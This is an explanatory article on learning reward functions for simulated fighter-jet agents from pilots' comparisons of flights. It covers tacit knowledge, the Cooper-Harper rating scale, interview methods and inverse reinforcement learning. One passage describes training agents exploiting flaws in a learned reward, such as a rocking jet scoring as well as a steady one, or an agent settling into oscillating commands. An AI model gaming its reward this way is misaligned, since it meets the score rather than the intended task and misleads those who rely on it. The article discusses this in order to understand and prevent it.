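# Learning Reward Functions from Pilots' Tacit Judgement

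## What does it mean to learn a reward function from pilots?

Learning a reward function from pilots means turning their judgement of flying into a formula that a computer can apply. Pilots watch recordings of two flights and say which was flown better. After many such comparisons, a program looks for a formula whose scores put the flights in the same order. The formula can then score flights that no pilot has watched, and it can serve as the goal for an artificial pilot that learns by practising in a simulator. The approach suits tacit judgement, meaning judgement that experts make reliably but cannot fully put into words or rules.

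The ideas come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to teach software to land and to fly aerobatics, usually with a reward they wrote themselves. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the reward from experts' preferences instead, with fast jets as their case study. One of their simulated tasks, a chase between two jets, is simple enough to illustrate all the terms.

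### One flight, step by step

In the chase, the leading jet flies erratically because a program feeds random inputs to its controls. The pursuer has to hold its distance, keep the other jet in sight and stay above a safe altitude. Each attempt lasts 20 steps of about one second each.

The *agent* is the program that flies the pursuing jet. At every step it receives the *state*, which consists of the positions, attitudes (which way each aircraft points and how far it banks), velocities and accelerations of both jets. It then outputs an *action*, which specifies how much pitch, roll, yaw and thrust to demand. A simplified physics engine computes the effect on the aircraft, and the next step begins. The full record of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A person flying the same simulator would produce the same kind of record, so the same scoring rule can be used for both.

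A *feature* is a quantity computed from the trajectory at each moment. Bewley and colleagues used 30 features, chosen with help from engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control. The features include the distance between the jets, the pursuer's altitude, its bank angle, the g-force on it, and the angle between its nose and the line to its target. Others measure how fast such quantities change from one step to the next.

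The *reward function* takes the features at one step and gives a single number. The sum of these numbers over all 20 steps is the *return*, the score for the whole flight. Training pushes the agent towards the way of flying with the highest return. If an aspect of good flying doesn't affect the return, training doesn't push the agent to learn it.

Learned agents already fly modified F-16s. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, reported one flying a converted standard fighter. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that agents flying the X-62A test aircraft made 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives no indication that pilots' preferences were used in training the agents for those intercepts.

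### Two senses of "handling"

Engineers have long asked pilots for their opinions, but mostly about an aircraft's *handling qualities* rather than to learn a reward function. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, defined these as the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can carry out the tasks that the aircraft's role requires. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, describe handling qualities as belonging to pilot and vehicle together in a given task, so they depend on the cockpit displays, the controls, the cues the pilot can see and feel, and the stress of the job, as well as the airframe.

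The *quality of handling* in one flight is how well a particular person or program flew on that occasion. Good flying doesn't prove that the aircraft is good. Cooper and Harper pointed out that a pilot can adapt to get essentially the same performance out of very different aircraft in a specific task, though adapting leaves less capacity for other duties and for planning ahead. A recording of a neat approach may therefore come from an aircraft that was exhausting to fly. In the chase, the aircraft stays the same and the flights differ, so a judge comparing two attempts compares the quality of handling.

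### A reward written by hand

For the chase, Bewley and colleagues wrote down this reward for each step:

reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × absolute roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

Everything inside the brackets is a penalty, so the best possible reward is zero. The pursuer gets that reward when it is above the altitude floor with its wings level, exactly 20 units from its target and pointing straight at it. If it is instead 30 units away, with its nose 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off the target and its wings banked at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), the penalties are 10 for distance, 2 for pointing and 2 for roll, and the reward is −14. At an altitude of 45, which is below the floor, a further penalty of 100 would lower the reward to −114.

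The weights 10, 5 and 100 set how much each kind of error counts relative to the others. With angles in radians, one radian of pointing error is penalised as much as ten units of distance, and one radian of bank half as much. Each step below the floor adds a penalty of 100. If a one-step dive below the floor brings the pursuer ten units closer to the right distance for the next eleven steps, it avoids 110 in distance penalties, so the dive gives a better total score, other things being equal. A pilot who regards the floor as absolute would need a different weight or a different kind of rule.

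Bewley and colleagues chose the numbers in the formula. They spent several hours developing the rewards for this task and two others, checking by eye that the resulting behaviour looked reasonable, and they say many other formulas would have been equally reasonable. They needed the formulas only so that a program could answer the comparisons in place of real pilots in their experiments. They also give the "difficulty and seeming arbitrariness" of designing rewards this way as the reason to learn them from people.

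The arbitrariness matters because small changes in the weights can reverse which of two attempts scores higher. Imagined attempts at the chase could differ in this way, with the pursuer staying above the floor throughout both. In one it reacts quickly and banks hard, and in the other it banks gently and takes longer to correct its distance.

| | Average distance error | Average line-of-sight error | Average roll | Return with roll weight 5 | Return with roll weight 10 |
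|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick flight | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −220 | −280 |
| Gentle flight | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −240 | −260 |

With the published weight of 5, the quick flight scores higher. Doubling the weight makes the gentle flight score higher, and the recordings don't show which weight is right. Two competent pilots could well disagree here. One may be thinking of how easily a slow response loses an erratic target, and the other of the next turn, when a jet already in a steep bank has little margin if the target reverses. Bewley and colleagues expect this kind of disagreement, because experts may agree that the chase trades speed of response against smoothness but still have vague and differing ideas of what each of these is and how much it matters.

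Their formula penalises the size of the bank angle at each moment but ignores how the angle changes, so it doesn't measure smoothness. At the same distance and pointing error, a jet that holds a steady bank of 0.4 radians gets the same reward as one that rocks from 0.4 left to 0.4 right every second, though hardly any pilot would call the two equally well flown. The same researchers' formula for a landing task does penalise rates of pitch, roll and yaw, along with g-force and changes of thrust. It has 15 terms, and somebody had to pick a weight for each.

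### Rewards in current practice

Researchers still commonly write rewards by hand, even in work that involves professional pilots. A clear example is *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, Demir and colleagues, April 2026). The team, at the manufacturer Turkish Aerospace, trained agents to fly loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half-loop followed by a half-roll) in simulations of the F-16 and the company's own jet trainer, the Hürjet. The agents are meant to help teach future pilots. The team's demonstration videos date back to 2024, so the work is somewhat older than the paper.

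Their reward has eight terms. Four measure how far the aircraft is from its target roll, yaw, speed and flight-path angle (the angle at which it is climbing or descending) at that moment. Each of these terms equals 1 − *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the error, so a perfect match scores 1, an error of one unit scores a half, and larger errors score closer to zero. The other four terms penalise changes in the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands from one step to the next, with larger changes penalised more. The team added these penalties because abrupt changes make the aircraft oscillate and vibrate. The total is a weighted average whose weights vary by manoeuvre, with flight-path angle counting most in a loop and roll counting most in a barrel roll.

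Real pilots were involved at one stage, when test pilots employed by the company flew the manoeuvres in a sophisticated simulator. Because such flying is expensive, the team collected only one trajectory for each manoeuvre. The agent earned reward for matching the pilot's attitude and speed from moment to moment. The pilots' flying set the agent's target, while the engineers decided how heavily to penalise each kind of deviation and how much jerkiness to tolerate. The engineers did not set these weights by asking pilots to compare pairs of flights.

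Cilan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded for copying a pilot will also copy the pilot's imperfections, so the example has to be exactly what the pilot intended. As an alternative, they drew up idealised trajectories from their own knowledge of the manoeuvres. Agents trained on these flew more smoothly but also seemed less human-like. The reward measures only the distance from whichever trajectory the engineers supplied, so people have to judge whether these agents are better models for a trainee.

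However, the weights may matter less in this setting than in the chase. The team found that exhaustively tuning the learning algorithm could produce equally capable agents from different weights. That is plausible when the target path specifies the right attitude at every step. The chase has no such path, because the other jet never flies the same way twice, so the agent has to rely much more on the weights.

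A companion paper, *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026), describes the process of writing a reward for an agent that brings a jet trainer back to level flight after a stall or spin. The team's first version rewarded only zero roll and a level flight path, and the agent's commands began to oscillate. The team then penalised rapid changes of command, and found that too heavy a penalty made the agent stop acting altogether. A third version, in which the reward for correcting one angle depended on the other, failed to produce an acceptable agent. The team also noticed that the agent's recoveries often exposed the pilot to negative g-forces, which push the body up against the straps, so it changed the training to end any attempt in which the force went below −2 g. The team saw both the oscillation and the negative g in the agent's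 flights before it added anything to prevent them.

The same trade-offs appear in newer work. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, published in October, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small uncrewed aircraft to pursue a manoeuvring target, a real-world task similar to the chase. Their reward function has seven hand-set weights. It rewards closing the distance but gives nothing extra for closing faster than a chosen safe speed, which discourages aggressive dives. It also penalises fast rotation and abrupt control movements. They set some of the penalties high enough that hard manoeuvring loses more reward than it gains through progress towards the target. The designers therefore decided how to trade speed against smoothness themselves.

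Language models can now help draft reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system that writes and tests candidate rewards from a plain description of the task. The average candidate fails, so the system has to run several times to find a good one. Better models should improve on that, but someone still has to write the description, and a pilot who cannot say what makes one chase smoother than another cannot put it into a prompt.

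### What a learned reward would be for

Bewley and colleagues have several uses in mind for a learned reward function. It could score trainees' flights, giving the same trajectory the same score every time, whereas an instructor's marks may drift over a long day or differ from a colleague's. If the function is a reward tree, which reaches each score through readable yes-or-no rules, trainees can also see where in the flight they lost marks. The function could also serve as the goal for training an agent that flies well by the pilots' standard and can demonstrate a manoeuvre in a simulator as often as students want to see it. Both uses would let more trainees benefit from the judgement of experienced fast-jet pilots, who are few and whose time is expensive. A model of that judgement could also be used in planning exercises and in testing other software without a pilot present.

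A reward used to train an agent must be accurate over a wider range of flying than one used to score trainees. Trainees mostly fly in ways that resemble the flights the pilots compared, so a scoring rule can work if it is accurate for ordinary flying. An agent in training tries thousands of strange flights and keeps whatever scores well. If the learned reward has a flaw like the one that lets a rocking jet score as well as a steady one, the agent may learn to exploit it, much as the recovery agent settled into oscillating commands. Bewley and colleagues expect engineers of practical systems to code some of what experts can state by hand and learn the rest from preferences. An altitude floor is easy to code, for example, while smoothness is a better candidate for learning.

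## Why can pilots recognise good handling but not fully describe it?

Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularised the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without knowing how they do it.

One example from flying is the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. To time it correctly, the pilot must judge the aircraft's height. Pilots agree that they judge height by eye more than by instruments or bodily sensation, but they struggle to explain how they use what they see. Flight manuals and instructors give inconsistent advice on the subject.

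Pilots may struggle to describe good handling because they follow rules they are no longer aware of, in which case patient questioning could recover the rules. Or they may have no such rules, in which case a researcher needs examples of their judgements.

### From rules to recognition

In the late 1970s the US Air Force funded two brothers at Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the operations researcher Stuart Dreyfus, to study how people acquire skills such as flying. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes a progression from following rules to responding without them. The brothers based their account of flying on interviews with pilots and on training manuals.

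| Stage | What the pilot takes in | How the pilot chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Instrument readings and simple visual cues, such as the angle of the horizon | Follows rules learned in advance |
| Competence | Recurring patterns, such as being too high on the approach to land | Follows guidelines for correcting each pattern |
| Proficiency | A whole situation, in which some patterns matter more than others | Recalls a maxim that suits the situation |
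| Expertise | A whole situation, much more finely distinguished | Responds without working anything out |
| Mastery | The same, in moments of complete absorption | Responds without even monitoring the result |

Even the step from novice to competence involves learning things that words can't convey. An instructor teaches "too high" by pointing out approaches that are too high until the trainee can see it, not by listing readings. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's earlier report, *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (1979), argued that pilots see such patterns directly, are unaware of the cues behind them, and can give no rule for computing them. Pilots' vocabulary can therefore make their knowledge look more explicit than it is. Two pilots may agree that an approach was too high, but an engineer can't work out from their words what to calculate.

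At the expert stage, the right response comes to mind along with the situation. Pilots told the brothers that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. Those who suddenly reflected on what they were doing flew worse.

This theory is mainly about flying, and a pilot comparing two recordings isn't flying. But *The Psychic Boom* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) also describes how pilots judge their own handling. Drawing on a conversation with Colonel Evan Griffith, an air-combat expert, it says that a skilled pilot in a dogfight senses whether his reactions suit the situation. He feels elated and "ahead of the plane" when they do, and uneasy and behind it when they don't. The uneasy pilot then has to look for what went wrong.

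The five stages have less evidence behind them than their wide use might suggest. The brothers didn't say how many pilots they interviewed or test whether pilots pass through the stages in order. They defended using people's descriptions by arguing that people behave differently in laboratories. They cited research on judges setting bail, who followed the published guidelines in an experiment but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in real courtrooms. Pilots who compare recordings at a desk may likewise fall back on the textbook standard when they know a researcher is collecting their answers.

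### Hidden rules or no rules?

The main rival account came from Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human experts. Feigenbaum thought that experts' rules become automatic with practice, much as people stop thinking about the steps of tying their shoes. In his view, experts still follow the rules, so an interviewer's job is to uncover them.

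Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, replied that experts no longer follow rules but have learned to distinguish a vast number of situations. They pointed out that when Feigenbaum himself suggested a rule to experts, the experts would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that the knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases".

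In their 1979 work on emergencies, the brothers also asked why performance improves so dramatically, and changes in style, if the beginner's rules have merely become unconscious. A defender of hidden rules can fairly answer that an automatic routine should be faster than a deliberate one and should also suffer when someone interrupts it to inspect the steps, so neither observation settles whether experts still follow the rules unconsciously.

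Some of the brothers' other evidence is out of date. They noted in 1979 that computers could not recognise faces or read handwriting accurately, and computers now do both. But the systems that succeeded mostly learned from large numbers of examples rather than following rules dictated by experts. This counts against the brothers' pessimism about machines but fits their account of how skill develops.

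Researchers can collect preferences without settling this dispute, because pilots only have to say which of two flights is better. But the dispute does affect how to interpret the reward tree learned from those preferences. If pilots apply hidden rules, the tree might recover something close to them. If pilots instead match each flight to situations they remember, the tree can still predict their choices, but its readable rules only approximate how pilots judge. A trainee scored by the tree might then lose marks for a reason no pilot had in mind.

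### How instructors read their instruments

The brothers cited one set of measurements from aviation, in De Maio, Parkinson and Thorpe's *Visual Scanning*, a mid-1970s study for the Air Force. Student pilots learn to read their instruments in a routine called a cross-check. In one version, patterned like a wagon wheel, the student starts at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, and returns to it after looking at each of the other instruments. De Maio and colleagues wanted to know whether experienced pilots also read their instruments in a fixed order.

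Researchers showed 12 student pilots and 12 instructors slides of the instrument panel of a T-37 jet trainer, each for two seconds. Some slides had an error on one instrument, and the pilots used levers to report whether the readings were correct. The researchers inferred the order in which pilots read the instruments from reaction times, not eye tracking. They reasoned that a pilot who always checks airspeed before heading should spot an airspeed error sooner. If a pilot reads the instruments in a fixed order, ranking them by reaction time should give the same result for small errors as for large ones.

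The instructors were more accurate than the students and slightly faster, averaging about 1.8 seconds compared with 2.0 for the students. Yet four students and no instructors passed the test for a fixed order. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quoted this as evidence against the view that skilled pilots follow rules.

The difference between students and instructors is real but smaller than it sounds. De Maio and colleagues ran 24 tests and, to avoid false positives, set a threshold so strict that only identical rankings passed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the median student scored 0.94 and the median instructor 0.77, so many instructors had a fairly stable order. De Maio and colleagues also pointed out that instrument readings change in flight but not on a slide. Instructors may have rechecked instruments out of habit, which would hide any fixed order.

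The study also doesn't show instructors breaking their own rules, because they had orders to present the wagon wheel as just one example and to encourage students to develop whatever cross-check worked best for them. It does give a small example of how pilots may have misdescribed what they do. Some had said they took in the whole panel at a single glance. De Maio and colleagues thought this unlikely of the instructors, because 11 of the 12 had average reaction times within the students' range.

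The researchers favoured the explanation that experienced pilots adapt their scanning to the task. In a second experiment, nine instructors, nine student pilots and nine university students searched grids of 50 numbers in sequence. The instructors started no faster than the others, but they improved by about nine seconds per grid over eight grids. Neither of the other groups improved reliably once the researchers excluded one student pilot who had started unusually slowly. The ability to learn where to look in an unfamiliar display is hard to write down as a routine, so this result arguably supports the Dreyfuses better than the one they relied on.

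Later researchers did track pilots' eyes. In *Is Pilots' Visual Scanning Adequate to Avoid Mid-Air Collisions?* (Colvin, Dodhia and Dismukes, 2005), commercial pilots flew by sight in a training device, and their scanning outside the cockpit did not resemble the systematic pattern that US aviation authorities prescribe. PsyPost's *Experienced pilots' eye motions are more structured when flying* describes a virtual-reality study in which more experienced pilots scanned in a more organised way, with fewer and longer fixations. These findings are compatible if experienced pilots have several orderly scans and choose among them as the situation changes. A program could then learn that structure, though a single routine in a manual wouldn't capture it.

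### Can pilots report their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what caused their own judgements and give a plausible theory instead. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had any effect.

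A pilot who says "the second flight was smoother" may likewise be sincere but wrong about why they preferred it. If position can sway a choice between stockings, the order in which a pilot watches two recordings might also sway the preference itself when the comparison is close.

Pilots can be wrong even about where they looked. Eye-tracking shows that they overestimate how often they look outside the cockpit and underestimate how often they check their instruments. Student pilots misjudge this more than experienced ones do.

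Experts also leave things out when they explain a skill. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) gives the example of experienced cooks who, unless they are also experienced teachers, struggle to break a familiar dish into steps a beginner could follow. If practice at teaching helps, flight instructors may be better than other expert pilots at describing what they notice, even if they can't describe everything.

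In an influential 1980 reply to the sceptics, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report a thought accurately if they voice it while it is passing through their attention. They are much less accurate when asked to explain its causes, or when asked after the memory has faded, because they then have to reconstruct an answer. On this view, a pilot thinking aloud during an approach can reliably report noticing that the speed is falling, but is less reliable when explaining an hour later why that approach was better than another.

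This reply justifies trusting some of what pilots say, but people can voice only what reaches their attention. If an expert recognises a bad approach without attending to the cues behind that judgement, thinking aloud won't reveal those cues.

### Tacit for different reasons

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2010 that knowledge can stay tacit for different reasons, and each has different consequences for anyone trying to collect it.

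Collins uses the term *relational* tacit knowledge for knowledge that is tacit only because nobody has said it. Experts may keep it to themselves or assume that the listener already knows it. An instructor might never mention that a particular jet responds slowly to the throttle because everyone on the squadron knows it. Asking a better question would reveal this knowledge with much less work than comparing hundreds of pairs of flights.

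*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down the equations for balance, but they don't help the rider. A pilot's sense of how firmly to pull out of a dive is probably somatic too. Engineers may be able to measure and model what the pilot does even though the pilot can't describe it, so learning from recorded flights looks most promising for this kind of knowledge.

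*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. One squadron may admire an approach as crisp while another regards it as showing off, and either may change its view after an accident. To learn this knowledge from preferences, researchers have to choose which group's pilots to ask. The resulting reward function reflects that group's standard at the time the pilots answered, so it can go out of date.

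### How much of a preference can words capture?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgement explicit criteria fail to capture. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts and built 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. A typical task is to predict which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for. They used choices people had already made in real life, partly because people being observed tend to express the preferences they can put into words.

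They divided what is predictable about these choices into three parts:

- The *verifiable* part is what a program can predict from fixed checks, such as whether computer code passes its tests.
- The *articulable* part is what criteria stated in words add, such as whether every step of a proof follows. A language model reads each text and scores it on these criteria.
- The remainder is what a model adds when it also trains directly on the texts and people's choices. Spangher and colleagues call this the *articulability gap*.

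Each model's score is how often it ranks a text that people chose above one that they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For votes on short stories, the model using checks and stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. These scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above chance, so explicit criteria captured about 57% of the preference that the full model could predict.

In most fields the gap was smaller. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more widely, and fixed checks alone captured from 13% to 80%.

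A gap could mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria, so they tested for this. Increasing the number of criteria for the short stories from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an endless search for criteria would reach only 0.668. Better wording and more capable language models as judges did not close the gap either. The researchers also removed cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story.

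Two people then read texts that the full model rated much higher than the explicit criteria did. They often found these texts clear, surprising or original but had trouble defining those qualities further, much as a pilot may call a flight smooth but struggle to explain what "smooth" means.

Leaving out the gap affects which work ranks highest. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group was highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the one using explicit criteria. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also used both models to rank AI-written texts. The texts that the full model ranked highest did fairly well on the explicit criteria, but the texts that ranked highest on those criteria did less well under the full model. An agent trained only on the rules that pilots can state might similarly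 follow them and still fly in a way that pilots dislike. Spangher and colleagues did not train an agent to check this, and nobody rated the AI-written texts.

The gap also depended on who was judging. Selections by experts, such as prizes, were the easiest to capture in words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. Tasks with more judges per decision tended to have larger gaps, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The judgements of a small panel of pilots might therefore be easier to put into words, but the correlation was moderate and the judges were evaluating texts, not aircraft handling.

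None of the 42 tasks involved a motor skill, so the percentages don't apply to flying. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense, and they leave open whether language models can acquire knowledge that depends on the body. A reader also has the whole story on the page, whereas a recording of a flight leaves out the forces the pilot felt.

In this work, programs found many of the criteria by examining texts and people's choices, and a language model applied them. A criterion could therefore count as articulable even if none of the people who made the choices could have stated it, so the gap may understate how much experts can't put into words. The programs' ability to find criteria this way is a hopeful sign for reward trees, which also depend on a program finding explicit rules behind choices that the judges can't explain.

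The method would transfer to flying. Researchers could build one reward function from the rules that pilots state and another from their comparisons, then test which better predicts the pilots' verdicts on new flights. The difference in accuracy would roughly measure what the stated rules miss.

In a footnote on their first page, Bewley and colleagues say that an expert's mental model is probably partly tacit and partly explicit. They work as if it were entirely tacit to find out how much is possible under that restriction, so their method never asks a judge for a reason. Some explicit knowledge still gets in through the engineers' choice of the 30 features. But the program has to infer even the altitude floor in the chase from which flights the judge prefers, although a pilot could have stated it in a sentence.

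## In what ways can a pilot's judgement be drawn out?

In Bewley and colleagues' method, a judge says only which of two flights is better. Other researchers have asked pilots to rate aircraft on a scale, talk through past emergencies, demonstrate manoeuvres, write down rules, and choose between options in a survey. Comparisons are worth using only if they provide information these methods can't, or provide the same information with less effort.

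### Rating an aircraft

The best-established method is the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969 to rate an aircraft's handling qualities from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The pilot flies a set task and then answers up to three yes-or-no questions. The answers narrow the ten ratings to a few, and the pilot picks the one whose short description fits best.

One suitable task is a landing that Bailey and colleagues describe. The pilot approaches on a line parallel to the runway but 300 feet to one side. At 200 feet above the ground, the pilot sidesteps to the centreline and lands. The sidestep forces the pilot to control the aircraft actively, which brings out problems that a straight approach might hide. The engineers decide beforehand what counts as desired and adequate performance:

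| | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown point, past the start of the runway | 1,000 to 1,500 feet | 750 to 2,250 feet |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 10 feet | Within 27 feet |
| Rate of descent at touchdown | Under 4 feet per second | Under 7 feet per second |
| Pilot-induced oscillation | None | No standard set |

A pilot-induced oscillation is a swinging motion that the pilot's own corrections keep going. A pilot who touches down in the right place by chance during one has not achieved desired performance.

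Suppose a pilot touches down 1,800 feet along the runway and 15 feet from the centreline, descending at 5 feet per second. All three figures are adequate and none is desired. The pilot then works through the questions that Cooper and Harper set out:

1. **Is the aircraft controllable?** The pilot must be able to keep control throughout the task while still attending to other duties, so an aircraft that demands undivided attention doesn't qualify. "No" means a rating of 10. This pilot never came close to losing control and answers "yes".
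2. **Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable workload?** "No" leaves ratings 7 to 9. Landing inside the limits isn't enough, because the effort also has to be reasonable for the job. This pilot worked hard but could still have answered the radio, so the answer is again "yes".
3. **Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement?** It doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the pilot wouldn't ask for a change. "Yes" leaves ratings 1 to 3 and "no" leaves 4 to 6. This pilot spent the last 200 feet correcting a nose that kept wandering, and answers "no".

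The final choice depends largely on *compensation*, which is the extra effort and attention that the aircraft's faults demand of the pilot.

| Rating | Aircraft | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Compensation is not a factor in reaching desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible faults | The same |
| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant faults | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
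| 4 | Minor but annoying faults | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable faults | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable faults | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major faults | Cannot reach adequate performance with tolerable effort, but control is not in question |
| 8 | Major faults | Considerable compensation just to keep control |
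| 9 | Major faults | Intense compensation just to keep control |
| 10 | Major faults | Will lose control at some point in the task |

The pilot didn't reach desired performance, which rules out a rating of 4, and chooses 5 because the compensation was considerable rather than extensive. If the same pilot had touched down softly on the centreline at 1,200 feet, but had needed to work moderately hard against the wandering nose, the rating would be 4.

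The ratings rank aircraft without measuring how far apart they are, which makes the scale *ordinal*. Cooper and Harper accepted that they couldn't show that the step from 2 to 3 was the same size as the step from 6 to 7, because there was no independent measure of quality. They worried that engineers would do arithmetic on the ratings anyway. For example, if two pilots both rate one aircraft 5, and rate another 3 and 7, each aircraft averages 5. Yet one pilot thinks the second aircraft is good enough as it is, and the other thinks it can't do the job with a tolerable workload. Cooper and Harper also discouraged ratings of 3½, 6½ and 9½, which would let a pilot avoid answering one of the three questions.

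Pilots record comments with their ratings because a designer who knows only that an aircraft was rated 5 doesn't know what to fix. Comments also show whether a pilot's objection came from the aircraft or from something irrelevant, such as misunderstanding the task. Bailey and colleagues call the comments the "real data" and the rating a shorthand for them. In one test programme, some pilots gave a 4 and others a 7 to aircraft that rolled too abruptly, and only the comments explained the difference. The pilots could all land well by moving the controls gently, but they disagreed about whether the fault had to be fixed.

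Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to comment during the flight or straight afterwards, before they forgot, and to describe what they saw and felt rather than translate it into engineering terms. They also recommended set questions, partly to bring out the trade-offs pilots make. Those answers could help someone design a reward function, because a pilot who reports giving up some accuracy on the centreline to avoid banking steeply near the ground reveals something about how much weight each should get.

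The scale is a poor fit for a reward function that scores flights, because it is meant to rate the aircraft. New test pilots tend to blame themselves for a bad landing, and Bailey and colleagues say they must learn to attribute it to the aircraft's characteristics. Someone judging how well the aircraft was flown has to do the reverse and treat the aircraft as fixed. Someone watching a recording also cannot feel how hard the pilot was working, which the second question depends on. Researchers could write a similar set of questions for recorded flights, but this new scale would need its own testing.

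Such a scale would still have the great advantage of a fixed standard of acceptability. Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to judge each aircraft against the needs of the task, not against the aircraft they had flown before. They thought that the concentration needed to fly each aircraft would help pilots forget the last one. Pilots still made comparisons, and hesitated to give a 1 in case a better aircraft came later. Bailey and colleagues recommend mixing good and bad aircraft through a test so that pilots can recalibrate. In practice, then, pilots need examples to apply even an absolute standard consistently.

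### Talking through past incidents

Interviews can uncover what a pilot noticed and which options the pilot considered. A widely used format is the critical decision method. Gary Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes questions about the cues experts rely on, the distinctions they perceive and their sense of what is typical.

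The interview has four stages. The expert recalls a real incident, builds a timeline of it with the interviewer, answers detailed questions about it, and considers what would have changed under different circumstances. Plant and Stanton used the method in *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents* with 20 helicopter pilots, whose jobs included search and rescue, carrying passengers and military flying. Each pilot spent 30 to 60 minutes discussing an unexpected, demanding event in which they had made the main decisions. The questions included what information they had used, what features they had been looking for, and whether they had ever doubted their decision.

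One pilot was flying passengers from London to Exmoor in worsening weather. The passengers were nervous and kept asking over the intercom whether they could land. The pilot lost sight of the ground where the descent should have begun, and had to fly lower to get below the cloud. In the interview, the pilot recalled seeing about 1,000 metres ahead and knowing from an earlier visit where certain features of the landing site were.

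To turn such accounts into data, Plant and Stanton cut each transcript into pieces no longer than about a sentence. They labelled each piece as prior knowledge, action or information from the surroundings, then sorted it into one of 33 narrower categories. In the Exmoor interview, 52% of the pieces concerned the surroundings, 38% the pilot's actions and 10% prior knowledge.

An engineer choosing features for a reward function could learn a lot from these answers. Visibility and familiarity with the site both affect what counts as a sensible descent, and a recording of the aircraft's position and speed contains neither. But the answers contain much less about handling. The largest group of actions in the Exmoor interview, at 42%, was "aviate", a label that covers any statement about working the flight controls but doesn't record how well the pilot flew.

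The analyst's choices also shape the result. Three people who applied Plant and Stanton's categories to 216 pieces of text matched the lead researcher's labels 80% to 85% of the time, so other people can use the categories fairly consistently. This agreement doesn't show that the categories are right or that the pilots remembered accurately. *Pilot decision making during dual engine failure on take off* applies three models of decision-making to interviews with airline pilots, because the models may lead to different recommendations for a cockpit decision aid.

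The method also depends on memorable events, and few routine landing approaches are memorable. Interviews are therefore better for finding out which factors a reward function should include than for setting their weights.

### Learning from how pilots fly

A pilot who can't describe good handling may still be able to demonstrate it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded flying. A typical program guesses the reward function's weights, trains an agent on the resulting reward, and compares the agent's flights with the expert's. If the agent banks more steeply than the expert, the program raises the penalty on bank and trains again. It keeps adjusting the weights until the agent flies like the expert.

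In the classic aviation work, from the 2000s, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng at Stanford recorded an expert flying aerobatic manoeuvres with a radio-controlled helicopter, several times each. No attempt was perfect, but the mistakes differed, so a program could line the attempts up in time and estimate the path the pilot had been aiming for. The helicopter then flew flips, rolls and loops by itself, often better than the expert had. Cilan and colleagues trained an agent on a single recording, and it copied the pilot's imperfections. Repeated demonstrations would help with that problem, but they wouldn't correct a mistake that the pilot makes every time.

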